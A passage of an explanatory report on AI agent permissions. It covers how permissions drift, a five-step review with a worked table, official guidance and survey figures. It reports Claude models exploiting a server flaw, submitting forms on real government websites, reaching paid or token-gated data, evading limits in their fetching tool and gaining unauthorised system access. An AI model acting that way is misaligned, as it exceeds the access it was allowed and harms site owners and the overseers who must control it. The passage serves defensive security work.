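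UK AISI now requires a reason each time it grants internet access and is adding finer network controls to its simulated networks. It had judged the risk of this access acceptable for earlier models and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The permission stayed the same while the models using it became more capable.

### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. The categories don't show how many agents were working,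 so they aren't evidence about teams of agents.

Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had already made "no internet" the default for cyber evaluations in August. That change followed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from an outside company's misconfigured test environment.

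An evaluation without live web access can't submit a form to a real agency. Many evaluations could use saved copies of web pages instead, though this would limit tests that need current information or depend on how a real site responds.

Internal use is harder to restrict because an employee who asks an agent to research something usually needs live pages. The agent rarely needs to submit forms, so the company could block submissions by default and let employees request exceptions. But blocking submissions would not have stopped Claude from reading restricted data. Since Claude also got around limits in the fetching tool, the network would have to enforce the restriction too.

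### A review that removes permissions

A company that already has an inventory of its agents can review their permissions in five steps:

1. Give each agent an owner. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, whom Zorz (2026) quotes in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, argues that the business leader who approved an agent should answer for what it does. The head of security should answer for its limits and for how quickly someone can stop it. This is a sensible division, because a security team can see that a permission is unused but may not know whether anyone needs it.
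2. Record when each permission began, why the agent needs it and when it expires. The expiry date must apply to the permission as well as the credential. AWS recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes, but an agent that can always request another one may keep the same access for years.
3. Compare the permissions granted with those used. AWS advises doing this every quarter and sells a tool that suggests narrower permissions based on activity logs.
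4. Revoke what the agent doesn't need, then try the call to make sure it fails. Software may keep acting on an old decision. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a customer-support agent that checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who later takes over one of its components can still use them.
5. Retest after any change of role, tool or model. Cross adds changes to prompts, and recommends a named owner and a record of the tests for every change.

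The comparison in step 3 shows what an agent did, which may differ from what its task required. If an HR agent were attacked as ServiceNow's was, its logs would show that it had used the pay function, and a company that set permissions from those logs would keep that function. The owner should therefore question used permissions as well as unused ones. If an agent needs a permission only once a year, the company can revoke it and grant it again when it is needed.

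Here is how a review of the office assistant's reply agent might go (an invented example):

| Permission | How the agent got it | Use in the past quarter | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up orders | Part of the original role | Daily | Keep |
| Read every customer's notes | Added after an access error | Daily, one customer at a time | Limit to the current customer |
| Issue refunds | Emergency cover for absent staff | None | Revoke |
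| Send from a manager's mailbox | Inherited from the person who set it up | Daily | Replace with the agent's own account |

A search for unused access would have found only the refund permission. The notes and the mailbox were in daily use, but the agent could do the same work with less access.

Between reviews, a company can slow the growth of permissions by setting a maximum for each agent. On AWS, this maximum holds even if someone loosens the agent's ordinary policy. Adding a permission above the maximum then takes two changes, and the company can authorize different people to make them.

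In an emergency, the company can grant an agent extra access that expires automatically after a few hours. It should also track how often it does this, because an agent that needs emergency access every week either lacks a permission its job requires or is compensating for a process that needs fixing.

### What official guidance recommends

The most detailed official advice is the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, which NSA (2026) announced on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May. Under the guidance, organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out agents that pay suppliers or change salaries.

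For agents already in use, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend:

- a registry of approved agents, compared periodically with those actually running, with no access for any agent that isn't in it;
- credentials that expire when the job is finished;
- logs of every change in privileges, with regular audits for drift;
- a ban on agents changing their own privileges;
- human approval before high-impact actions, with people deciding in advance which actions need it.

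The guidance also recommends starting with little access and adding more as the organisation gains experience. This is reasonable for a new agent, but it creates the same pressure as any other expansion, so each increase needs to be reversible. The agencies suggest reducing access after failures, but they don't specify how often to audit, so a company could call an annual check "regular".

The guidance suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, which looks weak for teams of agents. If they all read the same misleading report, their agreement adds little, and an attack that fools one model may fool another.

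The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing more specific lists. Its SP 800-53 catalogue contains security controls for information systems, and an "overlay" adapts them to a particular kind of system. NIST gave the project its current title, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October 2026, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. The project page lists separate overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems, but both are still proposed use cases. The only downloadable outline dates from January and covers predictive AI, so a company can't yet use a NIST overlay as a checklist for its agents.

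### What the survey figures measure

Zorz reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and three quarters had seen at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. Zorz does not name a sponsor for the survey. Nandakumara, who comments on the figures, is a vice-president at Illumio, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells products that restrict connections between systems.

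None of these figures measures how many agents have too many permissions. An action that no longer needs approval could be harmless, and a "warning sign" may not have involved any damage. Measuring excess access requires comparing the access agents have with the access they need, as MiniScope did for ChatGPT and Claude.

The survey is more useful where respondents gave answers that are hard to reconcile. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes. Most also agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat, yet when they named their two main controls, defining what an agent may do came last, chosen by about a quarter. The rest may still use such limits as a third or fourth control.

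According to Nandakumara, companies don't want to disrupt an agent that has become useful, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but they rarely do.

### What narrow permissions cost

Tightening access can delay legitimate work. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. In a broader security effort that began in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. As part of that effort, it also reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic was securing an entire AI company, so these disruptions are a poor guide to the work needed to review a five-agent team.

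A smaller company that removes permissions will mostly notice refused requests. It can limit the disruption by making the change at a quiet time, not just before the year-end accounts, telling users whom to contact, and restoring any essential permissions with an expiry date.

At the rates in MiniScope's simulation of Gmail use, an office that makes 200 requests a day would see between 36 and 120 approval prompts, and people would probably start approving them without reading them. In a related setting, Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use for longer than they should have.

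Human review worked in the AISI incident, where the reviewer faced one suspicious proposal on a project they knew. UK AISI still describes the margin as narrow in several cases, because it depended on people being vigilant. A company can help reviewers stay vigilant by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo and using fixed limits for everything else. If the payment agent can pay only registered suppliers, up to the amount of an approved invoice, nobody has to confirm routine payments.

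Separate identities also take work to manage. AWS distinguishes an agent's identity from the account it runs under and from the temporary credentials for a single call. If each of 20 agents has its own identity and account, the company has 40 lasting records to maintain. An agent that continuously uses 15-minute credentials needs 32 of them in an eight-hour day, so software has to issue them. Having all the agents share one account would be simpler but would undo the division of permissions between them.

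At ten minutes per permission, reviewing all 47 in the Nordic APIs example would take about eight hours a quarter. Cross recommends matching the effort to the consequences, with the strictest controls for agents that can change financial or personnel records. A company with little time could check those agents monthly and do yearly checks of agents that only look up public information, as long as it also reviews any agent whose access changes.
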